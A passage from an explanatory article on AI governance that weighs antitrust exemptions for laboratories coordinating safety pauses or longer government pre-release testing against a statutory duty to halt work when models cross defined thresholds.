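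Other critics say laboratories do not need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, argues that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk. Altman also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. Miller, too, thinks existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

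However, the Frontier Model Forum's director testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter model copying. The Forum would benefit from looser rules, but its members had a strong commercial reason to have that discussion, so their caution is some evidence that antitrust law does deter them. Kanter and Lehane are right that companies can already discuss threats and safeguards, but whether they can agree to stop training is a separate question.

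*Just Security* gives an example between these extremes. An executive order asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. If several laboratories wanted to offer 90 days but each feared losing customers by acting alone, they would have to agree to do it together. That agreement would limit output for two more months. An exemption for this one purpose would be easy to define, and the government would know exactly what the companies were doing with the time.

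### A legal duty to stop

Congress could avoid most of these difficulties by requiring the pause. If a statute required every developer to stop work when a model crossed a defined threshold, no laboratory would need a promise from its rivals, and smaller or less careful companies could not opt out. Felstead calls such legislation the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also preferred rules set in advance to any exemption, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not control the risks by themselves.

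Several bipartisan proposals in Congress would allow dangerous systems to be suspended or shut down, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. States have done more to require disclosure than to provide for suspensions or shutdowns. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

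A statute, like a private agreement, would have to specify what triggers the pause, who tests the models, and when work may resume. Legislators might choose badly, or take so long that the technology had changed. But they would have to debate the terms in public, where people with no stake in any laboratory could object.
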